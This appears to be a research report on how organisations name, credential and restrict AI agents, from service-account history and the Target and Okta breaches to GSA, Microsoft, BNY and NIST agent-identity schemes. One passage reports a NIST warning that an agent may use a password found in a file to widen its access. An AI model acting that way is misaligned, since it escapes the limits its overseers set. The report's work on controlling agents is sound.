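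Approval fatigue could also hide the effect of a label. If people approve nearly everything, an experiment will find almost the same approval rate for a "tool" and an "employee". Researchers could plant requests that a careful person would refuse and count how many are approved.

### Advisers, partners and junior developers

Developers often describe their work with agents in terms of human roles. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) analysed 154 written answers about how people would like to work with a coding agent. One person used the agent as an "assistant and advisor" for difficult or unfamiliar tasks, but always had the final say. Another, who had been coding for almost 30 years, wanted to be "as high up the org chart as possible" and never write another line of code.

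The same survey asked who should do each of 19 activities. Of the developers who regularly used coding agents, 86% said the final judgment on whether a change is ready should belong wholly or mainly to a human, and 69% said the same about designing the agent's working environment and safety boundaries. But 84% would leave throwaway prototypes wholly or mainly to the agent. Almost all respondents agreed that developers should answer for an agent's mistakes, however much of the work it had done.

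The role people give an agent can depend on the task. Ververs and colleagues described two ways of working with an agent. The developer can hand over a clearly defined piece of work and inspect the result, much as a client might with a contractor, or work through the problem together with the agent. Among agent users, 34% leaned towards working together on a familiar task that was easy to check, compared with 78% on an unfamiliar task with subtle requirements. If "partners" got closer attention than "contractors", it might simply be because people want a partner for harder jobs.

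Comparing an agent to a junior developer seems to suggest which controls to use, since companies commonly review a new programmer's code and restrict what they can change. In *From Correctness to Collaboration*, researchers at Google asked 15 experienced engineers to compare what they expected of an agent with what they expected of a junior human developer. The researchers chose this comparison themselves, and they studied how an agent should behave, not what access it should have.

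In another part of that study, the researchers analysed 91 instruction files that engineers at a large technology company had written for a coding agent. The engineers told it to follow the project's conventions, stick to the request and, in some cases, present a plan for approval before acting. The researchers liken this to the orientation a company gives a new employee. But an instruction does not restrict access. An agent that has been told to leave the customer database alone may still have the password, just as a junior developer might.

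Neither study tests whether developers who call an agent a "junior developer" give it narrower permissions or check its work more closely than those who call it a "tool". Role names may also be a poor way to ask about control. Wu, Wermke and colleagues first tried to measure autonomy with five roles that a user could play, including "collaborator", "consultant" and "approver". People who tested the questionnaire found these hard to interpret, so the researchers switched to a simple scale. The test had only three participants, but it suggests that two developers may mean quite different things by the same role.

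### What users think they have allowed

The permissions people think they have given an agent may differ from the ones it has. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) uses the term "perceived control contract" for the boundary a person relies on when they let an agent continue without asking again. People piece this boundary together from sources such as settings, written instructions, the product's documentation, words on the screen and the agent's past behaviour. They tend to treat all of these as a single boundary, although software enforces only some of them. An agent may fail to follow a written instruction, for example, and its past good behaviour doesn't guarantee that it will behave well again.

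Yan reconstructed 30 incidents from public reports about three coding agents. In 17 of them, a control worked as designed, but the user could not see what it covered or which part of the software enforced it. In five, the user treated a written instruction as if it were an enforced rule. In another five, the user didn't know the agent had a particular capability. Only three involved a control that the user understood correctly but that failed.

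None of the reports described anyone noticing a problem before the agent acted, and in 16 cases the person noticed only after damage had occurred. Yan chose well-documented incidents and classified them alone, so the numbers do not measure how common each problem is. People whose controls work as expected also have little reason to file a report.

A similar misunderstanding could easily arise in an accounts department. A manager might turn on a setting that requires approval for payments and assume that it also covers refunds. The setting would work as designed, but the agent could still issue refunds without approval. Being confident that they understand an agent doesn't protect people from this mistake. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73% of the 115 practitioners believed they fully understood what their agents did, although nearly half of the people in the interviews said they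 understood only partly or not at all.

An agent's label could also become part of the perceived contract. People may expect an "employee" to check with someone before doing anything drastic, and a "tool" to do nothing until somebody uses it. Yan did not test this, but if it happens, a label could change what people believe they have allowed without changing the permissions. If researchers then asked users what access their agent has, they would find a difference between "employees" and "tools" that does not exist in the system. They would need to check the account's actual permissions. In many organisations, an administrator sets these rather than the person using the agent.

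## How did organisations control service accounts, contractors and software robots?

Long before AI agents existed, administrators created accounts for programs that ran on their own and decided what those programs could do. These service accounts often had weaker controls than employees' accounts, perhaps because organisations designed their controls for people. Li (2026), who works on identity and access management (IAM) at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, makes this argument in *Securing the Future of IAM*. Li writes that for most of the field's history "identity" meant "human", and that firms reviewed people's access carefully but left service accounts with broad, permanent access that nobody audited.

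There is also a technical explanation. A program that runs at 3 a.m. can't read a code from a phone, and it stops working if someone changes its password without updating the program. Treating software more like a person could improve the controls on it if Li is right, but a new name would change little if the obstacle is technical.

### From background programs to cloud keys

Multics, a shared computer system that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and its partners developed in the 1960s, ran some programs that belonged to no particular person. One of them copied new files to magnetic tape in case a storage device failed. In *List of System Processes*, Saltzer (1967) gave the name and purpose of each of these programs, but left out any that ran under the system operator's login because the operator counted as an ordinary user. Each group of system programs had a distinct name so administrators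 could limit it to the files it needed.

According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), Saltzer published five design principles in 1974, based on his experience with Multics. A year later, he and Schroeder expanded that work into a tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which became the standard source for the principle of least privilege. They applied the principle to every program as well as every user, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error.

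Saltzer and Schroeder also distinguished an account from the person accountable for it. They defined a "principal" as the entity to which a computer system grants permissions, and a "user", loosely, as the individual who is accountable for a set of activities. A clerk's login is a principal with an obvious user, but a backup program's login has no user in this sense unless somebody agrees to be responsible for it.

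Later operating systems kept the basic arrangement. On Unix, background programs run under accounts with their own permissions, and on Windows an administrator can create an account for a program and give it a password. People installing programs often chose an account with very broad permissions so they didn't have to work out exactly which ones the program needed.

Cloud computing extended the arrangement to programs that use services over the internet. Such a program may identify itself with an API key, a long string of characters that it sends with each request. Anyone who copies the key can use it too, unless the service has other restrictions. A token does a similar job but usually expires. Security specialists now group these accounts, keys and tokens as "non-human identities". Li cites a 2025 list of their main risks by OWASP, a software-security organisation. The list includes failure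 to remove old identities, leaked secrets and excessive permissions.

### Three accounts from creation to removal

Suppose a finance department needs three new computer accounts: one for a clerk, one for a contractor who will clear a backlog of invoices, and one for a program that sends approved payments to the bank each night. The table shows how a typical organisation might handle them.

| Stage | Clerk | Contractor | Payment program |
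|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | Human resources records a new employee | A sponsor requests access for a contract | An engineer sets up the account while installing the program |
| Permissions | Follow from the job and team | Follow from the work in the contract | Whatever makes the program run |
| Login | Password and a second factor | The same, if the client insists on it | A stored password or key |
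| Person responsible | Line manager | Sponsor | Perhaps the engineer, by default |
| Removal | Leaving date | Expiry date or end of contract | When somebody remembers |

Organisations close the clerk's account most reliably because other departments, such as payroll, also need to know when the clerk leaves. Li writes that when someone leaves Coinbase, the human resources system notifies other systems, which remove the person's access within minutes. When someone changes teams, software recalculates their permissions.

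Employees who move between teams may still gain new permissions without losing their old ones, which Li calls "privilege creep". A personnel record helps control access only if the organisation keeps the record accurate and connects it to the computer systems.

A contractor may not be in the human resources system. The federal *Streamline Identity Management Playbook* recommends making a specific person, such as a sponsor, or a specific office responsible for ending a contractor's access. Agencies that fail to collect contractors' identity cards may have inaccurate records of who still works for them and may keep paying for unused cards, which cost $3 each per month in one government service.

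With an expiry date, a contractor loses access unless the sponsor renews it. If the sponsor forgets, a contractor who still needs access will soon complain. The payment program has no expiry date, so it keeps its access until someone removes it. The firm could add one, but a forgotten renewal would then stop payments to every supplier.

Over time, the people who understand the program's account also leave. If 15% of engineers leave each year, there is a 44% chance that the engineer who created the account will still be at the firm five years later (0.85⁵). When the engineer leaves, the firm removes their own login, but the program's account remains. Their successor may not know whether anything else depends on it. The successor has good reason to leave the account alone, because keeping it usually causes no visible trouble, even if nothing uses it, and deleting it could stop payments the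 same night.

The controls are therefore missing for different reasons. The program has no second login factor because nobody is there to provide one. It has no leaving date because the personnel system does not record when its work ends. Its permissions may be too broad simply because the engineer was in a hurry.

### Target and a contractor's login

In late 2013, attackers stole about 40 million payment-card numbers from the American retailer Target, along with personal information about as many as 70 million customers. Target's chief financial officer told Congress that the attackers had used a vendor's stolen login and password, according to MPR News' *Target hackers breached account security via Penn. heating contractor* (2014).

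The vendor was Fazio Mechanical Services, a small refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs how the attack probably happened. The committee's majority staff wrote it from press reports and outside experts' analyses before Target had finished its own investigation, so some steps in the reconstruction are uncertain.

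Attackers apparently sent Fazio emails containing malware at least two months before the breach and stole its login for Target's network. They entered the network on November 12. By November 30, they had infected most of Target's checkout terminals with software that copied card details as customers paid. Target learned of the breach from the Justice Department on December 12.

Fazio's work for Target had nothing to do with payment cards. *Statement on Target data breach by HVAC vendor Fazio Mechanical Services*, posted by the blogger Dissent (2014), reproduced the company's explanation that its data connection was only for electronic billing, contract submission and project management. But a former member of Target's security team thought the outside portal was probably not fully isolated from the rest of the network. If so, Fazio's permissions were suitably narrow, but the network had too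 few barriers to contain someone who got around them.

A second login factor might have stopped the attackers earlier. A former Target vendor manager said the company rarely required one from "low-level" contractors. Unlike an unattended program, Fazio's staff could have entered a code from a phone, so technical limits do not explain why the second factor was missing. Target may have judged contractors by the importance of their work, which would make a refrigeration firm seem harmless. Industry rules required a second factor for remote access to payment networks, but the billing system was technically separate from the checkout terminals.

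An account meant for software may have helped the attackers later. Outside analysts suggested that the attackers moved through the network using a default account name from an IT management product, although it is unclear how they would have found the password. Under the payment-card industry's rules, Target should have changed or removed default accounts it did not need.

Better control of the contractor's login could have blocked the attackers' route into Target's network, but Target also had other chances to stop the theft. Its security software raised urgent alerts when the attackers installed programs to send out the stolen data. The security team did not react, and it had not allowed the software to delete such programs automatically.

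### Okta and a service account

The 2023 breach of Okta, the identity-software vendor, involved a service account more directly. *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023), written by Okta's chief security officer at the time, is the company's own report of the breach.

The service account belonged to Okta's customer support system and could view and update support cases. An employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in Chrome on a work laptop, and the service account's username and password had been saved to that Google account. Okta thinks the attacker most likely got them by breaking into the employee's Google account or personal device.

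From September 28 to October 17, the attacker had access to files belonging to 134 customers. Some were recordings of web-browser traffic, which customers send to support staff to help diagnose problems. A few of these recordings contained session tokens, which keep a user logged in to a website. The attacker used the tokens to take over the sessions of five customers without logging in.

The password manager company 1Password reported suspicious activity to Okta on September 29, but Okta first suspected that the problem was 1Password's. Okta's investigators also missed the attacker's downloads in their logs for 14 days. They searched for files opened through support cases, but the attacker had used a separate "Files" tab, which produced a different kind of log entry. On October 13, another customer, the security company BeyondTrust, gave Okta a suspicious internet address. Investigators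 used it to find the service account on October 16 and disabled the account the next day.

Bradbury emphasises how the password leaked. *No, Okta, senior management, not an errant employee* (2023), an article from the technology site Ars Technica, argues that the service account's bad configuration was a bigger factor, which Okta understated. Both could be true. An outsider could have obtained the password through the employee's browser, and the account's configuration made the password so useful.

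A phone code would have been impractical for a program that logged in by itself, but Okta could have accepted the account's login only from known internet addresses. That check needs nobody present and might well have stopped this attacker. Programs also tend to do the same things in the same way each day, which should make unusual behaviour, such as opening files by a new route, easier to notice than it would be with a person.

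Okta disabled the account, blocked personal Google profiles in Chrome on work laptops and added monitoring to the support system. It also released a feature that makes its customers' administrators log in again if their network changes. These steps address the immediate causes, but none is a general rule for service accounts, such as requiring a named owner or a regular review of permissions.

### NASA's George Washington

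Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that repeats office tasks by using the same screens as a person. It can open emails, copy text and fill in forms. A basic RPA robot follows fixed instructions, unlike an AI agent.

In May 2017, the NASA Shared Services Center, which does administrative work for the space agency, put its first robot into service and named it George Washington. According to Route Fifty's *NASA’s newest employee isn’t human* (2017), the robot had its own computer, email account, permissions and role in the organisation. Its first job was to copy information from emails into human resources files. Jim Walker, a manager at the center, said the team thought of it "as a digital employee".

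Naming a software robot seems to have affected how one team set up its access. In SSON's *George Washington is as secure as Martha Washington*, a column for managers of shared office services, a project leader recalls that a contractor suggested naming the robot, which became George. The team then asked what they would do for "Martha", their name for any human user. They gave George an encrypted desktop, a directory entry, an email address and a unique identifier. Its screen had to lock every 15 minutes, and its password had to change every 90 days. Staff approved its access to each application through the same process they used for people, and they kept incompatible duties separate.

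This is unusually direct evidence that a label can affect access, because someone involved says the name was part of the reasoning. But it is one manager's recollection, and a robot with a plainer name might have received much the same controls. The team did not want to create new procedures, and procedures for human users already existed. NASA's security chief was also cautious about what would be the first robot of its kind in the federal government, and hired outsiders to test whether they could break in.

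The team had more difficulty copying Martha's login requirement. Federal employees and contractors log in with an identity card and a PIN, but the robot could not use a card in the usual way. The security chief granted temporary waivers, and the team discussed having a second robot supply PINs, or generate and change the other robots' passwords.

NASA also had to decide whether robotic process automation was a "system" or a "tool", which affected whether it needed its own security plan. The team chose "tool" because the robot used only existing databases, shared files and email accounts. Staff therefore treated the robot, named George Washington, as an employee when considering its access but as a tool when seeking approval to install it.

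The team argued that the existing controls were sufficient, partly because a robot, unlike a person, cannot study them and look for ways around them. That assumption was reasonable for software that followed a fixed script but is less safe for an AI agent that chooses its own steps.

NASA later used both "attended" and "unattended" robots. An attended robot runs while a person is present and uses that person's login, like the tool in the accounts department, while an unattended robot runs alone under its own identity. In April 2020, only six of NASA's robots in production were unattended, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *NASA considers security plan for growing fleet of unattended bots* (2020), while the agency had 55 automations in production. Route Fifty's *NASA’s bot crew streamlines manual processes* (2020) reported that the center had 72 robots by November.

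Auditors preferred unattended robots because the records showed that a robot had done the work. When an attended robot used a person's login, its transactions looked like that person's. Security staff preferred attended robots because unattended ones raised extra security issues. Auditors also asked how NASA knew that someone who started a robot by email had the right to do so. In response, NASA recorded who started each process and checked that person's authority. NASA could then use an unattended robot's log to identify both the robot and the person behind its work, which solves part of the problem raised by Saltzer and Schroeder's definitions.

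### Controls for "digital workers"

The Office of Management and Budget's *Enabling Mission Delivery through Improved Identity, Credential, and Access Management* (2019), known as M-19-17, is a federal policy that requires agencies to make the identities of automated technologies, including RPA and AI, "distinguishable, auditable, and consistently managed". Agencies must be able to update and revoke a software robot's credentials. They must also remove access when an employee or contractor leaves, and both groups generally have to log in with the same type of identity card. For these controls, the policy treats employees and contractors alike and software as a separate category.

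The *Digital Worker Identity Playbook* (2021, last updated April 2025), from the General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to other federal agencies, explains how to put this into practice. It defines a digital worker as software that performs a task much as a human user would and makes decisions on its own, using AI or other means. Agencies do not have to follow this guidance.

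GSA found that agencies usually tried to apply their procedures for people to digital workers. This caused problems when, for example, a form had a space for the location of the digital worker's workstation but none for the name of the person who maintained the digital worker. Other agencies ran digital workers under service accounts or shared accounts, which made them hard to tell apart from other software.

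GSA recommends scoring each digital worker on six factors. The table applies this method to two versions of the invoice agent, assuming that each handles ordinary business data and uses the internal network and the internet. One version runs with a clerk present and the other runs alone. In both, a human approves each payment.

| Factor | Clerk present | Runs alone |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision while running | 0 | 10 |
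| Most sensitive data it can reach | 5 | 5 |
| Network connections | 10 | 10 |
| Effect of its output on other organisations | 25 | 25 |
| Account privileges | 10 | 10 |
| Acts on its conclusions after human review | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 55 | 65 |

A score of 55 is at the top of the "moderate" range, while 65 is "high". Letting the agent make payments without human review would add only 5 points. Giving it access to personal information would add 50, making either version "critical". An agent in an accounts department could easily have that access, because some suppliers are individuals whose names and bank details are personal information. The scores depend far more on the data and the possible consequences than on human approval, and the software's name doesn't affect them.

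The controls become stricter as the score rises.

| Level | Score | Login | Maximum password age | Human owners reconfirm responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–35 | A password may be enough | No set limit | Not required |
| Moderate | 36–55 | At least two factors | 180 days | Every year |
| High | 56–90 | Hardware-protected key | 90 days | Every year |
| Critical | 91 or more | Hardware-protected key | 90 days | Every six months |

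At the moderate level and above, each digital worker has two human owners. The sponsor, who must be a federal employee, is responsible for the digital worker's compliance. The custodian, who can be an employee or a contractor, runs it day to day, changes its credentials and monitors its work. The custodian must have access comparable to the digital worker's, which makes it harder for someone to use the software to reach data they could not otherwise see. For critical digital workers, GSA suggests making a senior official, such as the chief information officer, the sponsor.

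Under the login rules, a hardware-protected key can answer a login challenge automatically, so no person has to respond. The server sends a random value, a device signs it with a secret key that cannot leave the device, and the server checks the signature. Someone who copies the program's settings file does not get the key. But an attacker who takes control of the running program may still be able to use the device, so the program also needs narrow permissions.

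Some of GSA's rules still seem written for people. At the moderate level, GSA allows logins to include a fingerprint or other biometric, which a program cannot supply. It also sets a 90-day limit for passwords at the two highest levels, although it elsewhere bans passwords at those levels. Administrators will have to decide which rules make sense for software.

GSA's suggested names are less human than NASA's. If a directory requires a first and last name, GSA recommends using the department as the first name and "DW" with a number as the last. The invoice agent might be called "CFO DW12", after the chief financial officer's department, rather than "Heath Ledger". Someone reading a log can then see more easily that the account belongs to software.

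The last step in GSA's current process is removing the digital worker. The agency checks whether it still needs the worker, saves the relevant records, disables the worker's accounts and informs the worker's owners. Regular reviews partly replace the leaving date that an employee would have. They work only if owners answer honestly, and an owner who confirms everything every year would keep an abandoned account active.

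### Was the problem that programs aren't people?

The technical explanation is convincing for passwords. Suppose the department's payment program uses one account, whose password is stored in five different settings files. Every 90 days, an engineer has to change all five copies. If there is a 2% chance of missing each copy, the chance of a failure is about 10% at each change (1 − 0.98⁵) and about 33% over a year of four changes. An engineer who wants suppliers to be paid on time might reasonably ask for a password that never expires.

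The difficulty depends on the technology, though. NASA's proposed password robot could have changed the other robots' passwords, and Li describes systems that replace permanent keys with short-lived certificates and renew them automatically. Where such tools are available, nobody has to update five settings files by hand. An organisation may still keep its old accounts because replacing them is expensive and could stop something important from working.

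Technical limits do not explain why a service account has no owner or has more access than it needs. An account can have an owner even if it runs when nobody is present, and administrators could limit a program to the files it needed as early as the 1960s. At Okta, the service account's password was among an employee's saved credentials, which suggests that a person had used it in a browser. Somebody was therefore probably available to provide a second factor, at least for that login.

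Accounts used by people are not always tightly controlled either. Target apparently required less of a small contractor's staff than it could have, and Li's description of privilege creep is about employees. These cases suggest that whether a person uses the account matters less than whether somebody has both a reason and a convenient occasion to review it. Employees provide such an occasion when they join, change jobs or leave, while a program may run for ten years without one.

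A label could help if it leads staff to a better procedure than they would otherwise use. NASA's team had detailed rules for human users, so thinking of the robot as a human user, George Washington, gave them a useful list of controls. The same approach would help little at a firm where employees share passwords and keep their access after they leave. Treating software like an employee can also bring in rules that do not suit it, as GSA found. Okta's *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026) warns that many teams now give AI agents service accounts or shared keys, so the choice of procedure still affects what these agents can access.

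## What accounts and access do organisations give AI agents now?

An AI agent usually borrows the access of the person using it, has its own account, or shares a service account with other software. The arrangement affects how much the agent can reach and whether anyone can later tell what it did, but it doesn't reliably show whether people think of the agent as a tool, an employee or something else.

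### Borrowed, separate and shared accounts

Suppose a sales team wants an agent to read customer records and prepare notes before each sales call. The quickest way to give it access is for a salesperson to enter their own password, or to run the agent on a laptop where they are already logged in. The customer database then treats the agent as the salesperson, so the agent can do anything the salesperson can, including deleting records.

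Delegated access is a more limited way for an agent to borrow a salesperson's permissions. The agent sends the salesperson to the company's login page, where they sign in and approve specific permissions, such as reading records but not changing them. The login service then gives the agent a token, so the agent never sees the password. Each time the agent requests a record, the database checks that the salesperson may see it and that the token covers it. Many systems do this with OAuth 2.0, a standard for issuing and using such tokens.

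An agent with its own account can work overnight, when no salesperson is logged in. An administrator registers the agent and chooses its permissions, and the agent proves its identity with its own credentials.

With a shared service account, an engineer gives the agent a password or key that other programs already use, such as the one that lets the newsletter software look up customers' addresses. Nobody has to approve a new account, so the agent can start work the same day.

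| Arrangement | Who grants access | What the agent can reach | What the log shows | What ends the access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person's login | The salesperson, perhaps without telling anyone | Everything the salesperson can reach | The salesperson | A new password, or closure of the salesperson's account |
| Delegated access | The salesperson, within limits an administrator sets | Only what the salesperson can reach and has approved | The salesperson and, if the system records it, the agent | The token expires, or someone withdraws consent |
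| Its own account | An administrator | Whatever the administrator allows | The agent | Someone disables the account |
| A shared service account | Whoever holds the password or key | Everything the account can reach | The shared account | A new password or key for every program on the account |

The shared account is the hardest to investigate and to shut off. As NIST points out, a fixed API key does not prove who is using it, so the log would look the same whether the agent, the newsletter software or a thief had read a record. Changing the key to stop a misbehaving agent would also stop the newsletter until someone gave its software the new key.

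### 200 customer records or 10,000

Suppose the company has 10,000 customer records and lets each salesperson read only the 200 that belong to their own customers. An agent with delegated access can read a record only if it is in both U, the set of records the salesperson may read, and A, the set that the agent's permission covers:

records the agent can read = U ∩ A

U contains 200 records, so the agent can read at most 200. If the salesperson approves access only to the records of the 15 customers whose contracts end this month, the agent can read only those 15.

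When the agent uses its own account, only its permissions (A) limit what it can read, not a salesperson's. If an administrator gives it application-wide permission, which covers everything in the database, it could read all 10,000 records, 50 times as many as the delegated agent.

The type of account doesn't determine how many records an agent can reach. A sales director who is allowed to read all 10,000 records could delegate that access to an agent, and an administrator could limit an agent's own account to the 200 records that the salesperson sees, or to fewer. To know what an agent can reach, someone has to check its permissions as well as its account type.

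Application-wide permission causes a further problem when the agent answers salespeople's questions. The database checks whether the agent may read a record, but it cannot identify the salesperson who asked. The agent's own software has to withhold the other 9,800 records from each salesperson, and if it fails, people can learn about a colleague's customers by asking the agent. In their concept paper for NIST, Booth and colleagues raise the subtler problem of deciding whether a user may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources.

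An agent with delegated access can also leak data through its memory. If 50 salespeople with 200 customers each use the agent, it may read all 10,000 records in a month without exceeding anyone's limit. According to Microsoft, agents typically keep their memories in a shared store, and software filters them by session when the agent retrieves them. The agent's own permissions cover the store, so a fault in the filter could show one salesperson's notes to another, even though the customer database had enforced every limit correctly.

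### The categories in Microsoft's software

Microsoft's identity service for agents, Entra Agent ID, distinguishes "interactive" agents, which act for a signed-in user, from "autonomous" agents, which act as themselves. Microsoft supplies separate access-rule templates for each kind. The distinction resembles the difference between a tool that someone operates and an employee who works alone, but it depends on whose permissions the agent uses, not on what people call it.

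Each agent's identity comes from a "blueprint", a template that holds the credentials and policies for one or more agents. The identity has its own permissions but no password or key, so the blueprint obtains tokens for it. Microsoft says new agents start with limited permissions, such as delegated ones inherited from the blueprint. The agent, its owner or its sponsor can request more.

The "digital worker" is Microsoft's closest equivalent to an employee. Microsoft describes it as an agent with a mailbox, file storage and a presence in Teams, its chat software. Its example is an AI sales representative that answers email, appears in the organisation's address list and has a human manager on the organisation chart.

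This AI sales representative needs both an agent identity and a user account. Microsoft tells administrators to give the user account email and file permissions, and to give the agent identity application-level permissions for systems that do not require a user. The agent could therefore look like a colleague in Outlook while having a program's application-wide access to the customer database.

The digital worker pattern widens an agent's access because it comes with a mailbox, but administrators often choose it because the agent needs a mailbox.

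In other ways, Microsoft's software doesn't treat agents like employees:

- A company can run many copies of an agent under one identity, and Microsoft advises against giving each copy its own. Few firms would want 20 clerks to share a login.
- Administrators can write rules that add users to groups automatically, but Microsoft says these rules do not work for agents' user accounts, so someone has to assign an agent's groups by hand.
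- When an administrator deletes an agent's identity, its user account stays in the directory. The account can no longer log in, but it does not appear as disabled or deleted until someone removes it separately.

A few features are closer to how organisations treat contractors. Microsoft says the sponsor field on an ordinary user account is mainly for guests from outside the organisation. One agent can also create a temporary identity for another, let it inherit permissions from a blueprint and delete it when the session ends. Anyone who stole the temporary agent's access could use it only until the identity was deleted.

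Microsoft has also tried to prevent agent accounts from being abandoned, as older service accounts often were. If someone creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, that person usually becomes the sponsor automatically. A newer workflow transfers sponsorship when a sponsor changes jobs or leaves. These rules ensure that a sponsor is on record, but a developer who became one by default may know little about the agent's business purpose and may not realise that they are responsible for the agent.

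### BNY's "digital employees"

BNY, a large American bank, calls a bundle of AI agents a "solution", according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025). The solution becomes a "digital employee" when the bank gives it a login ID and an email address. The chief executive, Robin Vince, said this lets it "essentially operate as a human would inside the environment".

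When BNY calls an AI agent a "digital employee", part of what it means is that the agent has its own login. Readers can't infer from the term how many records that login can open.

BNY's *AI In the Next Phase* reports that the bank has more than 100 digital employees with "distinct personas, credentials and supervisors". A feature article, *Banking on change*, puts the number at nearly 140. Each has an avatar and a staff number in the bank's directory, and a supervisor gives it work and checks the results.

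Fast Company's *A look at how this bank is leading the AI workforce revolution* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the digital employees could use the same software as human workers, but the bank kept each team's data separate. A digital employee that found a security flaw could write a patch and install it once a human manager approved it. The bank had not yet given its digital employees email or Teams, but planned to, partly so they could contact a manager about problems they could not solve.

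Most of this would suit a junior engineer, but firms also restrict and review ordinary software in these ways. BNY's chief information officer, Leigh-Ann Russell, says in a statement quoted in *Your AI agent can be a teammate* (Ferrazzi and Smith, 2026) that the bank monitors digital employees with "the same rigor we expect across our technology estate", and that people remain accountable. BNY apparently describes agents as employees when discussing their place in a team, and as software when discussing how it controls them.

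BNY could test whether the title "digital employee" affects access by comparing the permissions of its digital employees with those of its other agents and solutions that do similar work. The comparison would be most useful for a solution that became a digital employee, since BNY could list what it could reach before and after it got a login. Any new access beyond the mailbox and the directory entry would need another explanation.

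### NIST and the standards for agent identity

Booth and colleagues proposed a NIST project that would help access systems distinguish AI agents from people, link each agent to the user it acts for and record the agent's actions under its own identity. The project would initially cover agents within organisations, not unfamiliar agents from outside.

Their questions to the public include how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions are hard to predict. An engineer can list the files that a payment program will open, because it opens the same ones every night. The sales agent might need a customer's contract for one call and a complaint history for the next. An administrator who allows everything the agent could need gives it more access than most tasks require, but allowing only the usual files will sometimes leave it unable to finish a task.

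The concept paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In an August post based partly on those responses, NIST recommends treating agents as "first-class entities", with their own identifiers, credentials and permissions tied to the user or system operating them. An agent would then have a separate identity, as an employee does, but remain attached to its operator, as a tool does.

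That attachment is harder to maintain when agents pass work to other agents. NIST points to a draft standard called Transaction Tokens, meant to carry information about authority along a chain of people and agents so that the authority can be reduced at each step. Suppose the sales agent is allowed to read a salesperson's 200 records and asks a research agent about one customer. Ideally, the research agent would receive permission to read only that customer's record. If the sales agent passed on its own token instead, the research agent could read all 200.

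NIST also warns that narrow permissions may not fully contain an agent. An agent trying to finish its task may find a password that someone left in a file and use it to get more access. A firm that limits the sales agent to 200 records would also need to keep the database administrator's password out of the folders the agent can read.

The work is still at an early stage. NIST followed the August post with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October, and its cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) is still asking for comments on the project. The centre's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now calls the systems "SI agents" ("SI" is short for "super intelligence"), where the concept paper called them "AI agents". The page otherwise describes the project in nearly the same words as before, so in at least this case the new label has not visibly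 changed the proposed controls.

Other standards groups have not settled the matter either. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper, concludes that existing frameworks can handle simple agents but that highly autonomous ones raise unresolved questions about delegated authority. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that identifying agents came up repeatedly at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. Flanagan asks why organisations want to identify agents and what doing so means for the people the agents act for. A log linking each of the sales agent's lookups to a salesperson would help to explain a mistake, but it would also record that salesperson's day in detail.

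### What the surveys found

Four surveys give an idea of how common these arrangements are. Their sponsors all sell products for managing identities or access, so they benefit if companies think their current controls are inadequate.

| Sponsor | Fieldwork | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Strata | September and October 2025 | 285 IT and security professionals |
| Teleport | December 2025 | 205 infrastructure security leaders |
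| Aembit | January 2026 | 228 IT and security professionals |
| Token Security | January 2026 | 418 IT and security professionals |

The Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit that studies computer security, ran the online surveys for Strata, Aembit and Token Security. Each company paid for its survey and helped write the questions. Teleport hired a market research firm to interview people by telephone.

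In the Aembit survey reported by Baron (2026), 52% of organisations said they typically use an application or workload identity to represent an agent when it performs an action. A workload is a running program, and a workload identity lets other systems recognise that program, often through a credential that it receives when it starts. Of the organisations surveyed, 43% used a shared or generic service account, 36% gave the agent a dedicated identity, 31% let it operate under a human user's identity and 12% were unsure.

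These figures add up to 174%, so many respondents must have chosen more than one answer. If the unsure respondents chose nothing else, the others chose an average of about 1.8 arrangements (162 ÷ 88). The categories may also overlap, because a workload identity that belongs to a single agent would also be a dedicated identity.

Baron's report summarises the result as "Most AI Agents Do Not Operate as Distinct Identities", but the percentages count organisations, not agents. A company with 99 agents on dedicated identities and one on a shared account would count once under each answer. The executive summary also leaves out the 36% of organisations that use dedicated identities. The survey shows that borrowing and sharing are common among the organisations that responded, but it doesn't show that most agents do either.

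The title of Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) is also worded more strongly than the survey answers support. In the survey, 32% said they could "very clearly" distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. The title counts the other 68% as unable to do so clearly, which would include anyone who thought the difference was fairly clear but not very clear.

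### How much access is too much?

In the Aembit survey, 74% of respondents agreed that AI agents often receive more access than they need for their tasks (53% "somewhat" and 21% "strongly"). This figure measures opinion about a general statement, as nobody compared the agents' permissions with their tasks. Some people also tend to agree with any statement in a survey, which may have raised the figure.

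Answers to a separate question about how organisations determine an agent's access may explain this. The most common answer was predefined rules or automation logic (25%), followed by the permissions of the person making the request (23%). Only 18% said access typically depends on the agent's own permissions, and 11% said it comes from a shared account. About half (52%) said agents at least sometimes inherit access intended for a person or another system.

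Inherited access is not always excessive. In the sales example, an agent that inherits a salesperson's access to 200 records through delegation has a fairly tight limit, but one that inherits the newsletter software's access to all 10,000 does not, unless it needs them all. The survey question groups both cases together.

In Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026), 70% of respondents said that AI systems have more access than a human in the same role would (51% said "slightly" more and 19% "significantly" more). Teleport defined AI in infrastructure broadly, including chat interfaces and communication between machines, so the answers are not only about agents.

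An AI agent can have more access than a person and still have no more than its work requires. For example, a salesperson might handle 200 customers because one person cannot handle 10,000, but an agent that looks for duplicate customer records has to read all of them. People's permissions are also an imperfect standard, since employees often keep access they no longer need.

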